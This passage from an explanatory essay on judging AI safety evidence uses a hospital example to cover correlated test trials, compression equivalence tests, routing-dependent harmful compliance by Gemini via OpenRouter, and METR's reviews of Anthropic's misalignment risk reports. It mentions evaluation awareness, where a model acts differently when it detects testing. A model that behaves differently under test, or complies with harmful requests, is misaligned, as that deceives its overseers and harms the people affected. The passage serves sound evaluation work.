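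The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the test's author wrote 50 scenarios and reworded each one 20 times. If the model always treats the 20 versions alike, the hospital has run only 50 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. If the versions are only partly alike, the limit falls in between. A common approximation is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 208 independent trials, and the limit is about 1.4%.

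The bound also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts concern children and the model answers all of them safely. If the hospital then assigns the model to its children's clinic, where every message concerns children, it can rule out only failure rates above about 3%, or 30,000 in a million, which is ten times the original figure. The test gives no bound for kinds of messages it left out.

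Deliberate attacks are even harder to account for, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and can repeat any prompt that makes the model fail. Evaluation awareness also makes trials a less reliable guide to behavior in use, because a model that can tell it is being tested may act differently.

### Equal averages after compression

A compressed model can pass an equivalence test on its average score while many of its answers change, because the answers that improve tend to offset the ones that get worse.

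Suppose the hospital compresses its model and tests both versions on the same 1,000 medical questions. Sixty correct answers become wrong and 60 wrong answers become correct, so the scores are equal. Because both versions answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong, and is √(60 + 60)/1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval, the usual choice for an equivalence test at the 5% level, runs from −1.8 to +1.8 points. The compressed model therefore passes a test that allows a difference of up to two points, even though 12% of its answers switched.

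Using more questions would narrow the interval and make the models look even more equivalent, but the same share of answers would still have changed. If individual answers matter, the hospital needs a separate limit on new errors, such as the share of emergencies that the original model recognized but the compressed one misses. It should also run the original model twice to measure how much its answers normally vary between runs.

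### One name, several systems

A test result is useful only if the hospital later gets the system it tested. In June 2026 a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview both directly through Google and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, using the same instructions and visible settings. A panel of 11 AI graders judged that the model complied harmfully with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent directly to Google.

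The researcher then used OpenRouter to select two routes to the model. Both reported the same dated version, but the model complied with about 27% of the requests through one route and only a few percent through the other. The dated version also didn't behave consistently over time. By a simpler measure, which counted explicit statements of acceptance, compliance through OpenRouter was 57% in each of the first two runs, then 35%, 39% and 19%, all within twelve days.

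Between those first two runs, 36 of the 100 decisions changed even though the total stayed at 57%. Randomness in the model's word choice can explain these changes, but it can't explain a fall from 57% to 19% as easily. The experiment covered one model name, with one answer per request in most of the runs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It also can't show whether the routes differed in weights, hidden instructions or something else. The labels for the two routes came from OpenRouter itself.

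The cause may not matter much to a user of the model, since a provider can change the weights or anything around them without changing the model's name. The European code partly accounts for this. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs, and the code's comparisons apply to a single version of each model. But no one would have learned about the change in Gemini's answers from a version label alone.

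The hospital can protect itself by testing through the same route its patients' messages will take and repeating a small, fixed set of prompts every week. One hundred prompts would be too few to show that two models are equally safe, but they would have been enough to reveal a fall like the one in June, or a rise of the same size.

### What METR thought Anthropic's evidence supported

Outside reviewers can also judge whether the evidence supports a claim as strong as the developer's. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected their behavior everywhere. Its four supporting arguments drew on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how the company had trained the new models, and direct tests of their alignment.

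The argument from earlier models is a claim of similarity, so it is only as strong as the evidence that the earlier models were sound and that the new ones resemble them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Each of the four arguments alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are meant to justify "very unlikely". Combining them strengthens the case only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two checks that each miss a fault 20% of the time would both miss it 4% of the time if their failures were independent, but 20% of the time if they failed for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could be such a reason, because it could affect the tests of both old and new models.

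Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

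The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, that conclusion doesn't apply to a more capable successor, even one with identical alignment scores. Such a successor would fail the European code's benchmark condition because it would score higher on tests of ability. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted a claim about the present risk from particular models, but not that the same evidence had shown those models to be aligned.

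In the later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to private data and reached a similarly divided result on another danger. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A hospital or regulator that read only the word "low" wouldn't learn how close the models might be to needing a different verdict.

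### Rewriting a loose claim

Suppose the hospital's supplier writes, "The new model is as safe as the old one." Nobody can check this claim, because it doesn't specify which systems and messages it covers or how large a difference would make it false. It also has no end date, so the supplier could repeat it after a year of updates.

Evidence from inside the models needs the same precision. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend that anyone explaining a change between two versions of a model link each finding to the data, prompts and settings that produced it. They also recommend placebo controls to separate the effect of a particular change from general drift. For example, a supplier that suppresses the internal pattern for recognizing tests should also suppress a random pattern for comparison. A supplier that made no internal comparison should state that in the claim.

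The table rewrites the supplier's sentence using invented results for the hospital's appointment desk.

| What the claim specifies | Wording |
|---|---|
| Versions | The new model, dated November 9, 2026, compared with the old one, dated August 6, 2026. Both ran through the supplier's own service with the hospital's current instructions, default settings and access only to the appointment calendar. |
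| Inputs | 5,000 messages from different adult patients, drawn at random from those sent to the appointment desk between September and November 2026. The test did not include deliberate attacks. |
| Tolerance | Doctors who didn't know which model had replied found 50 harmful replies from the old model and 48 from the new one. At 95% confidence, the new model's rate is at most 0.3 percentage points higher, within the margin of 0.5 points set before the test. |
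| Individual losses | In a separate random sample of 400 urgent messages that the old model had handled correctly, the new model mishandled none. At 95% confidence, it mishandles at most about 0.75% of such messages. |
| Permitted later changes | The hospital may update the clinic's opening hours in the instructions. The claim lapses after any other change to the weights, instructions, tools, filters or route, or if the weekly check shows a shift beyond its usual variation. |
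| Internal evidence | On 1,000 of the messages, the new model gave 10 harmful replies normally, 12 with its pattern for recognizing tests suppressed, and 11 with a random pattern suppressed. The supplier ran this experiment and the hospital has not repeated it. |

With this version, the hospital can replace the old model at its appointment desk. A doctor who wants to use the new one in the emergency department can see that nobody has tested it for that.
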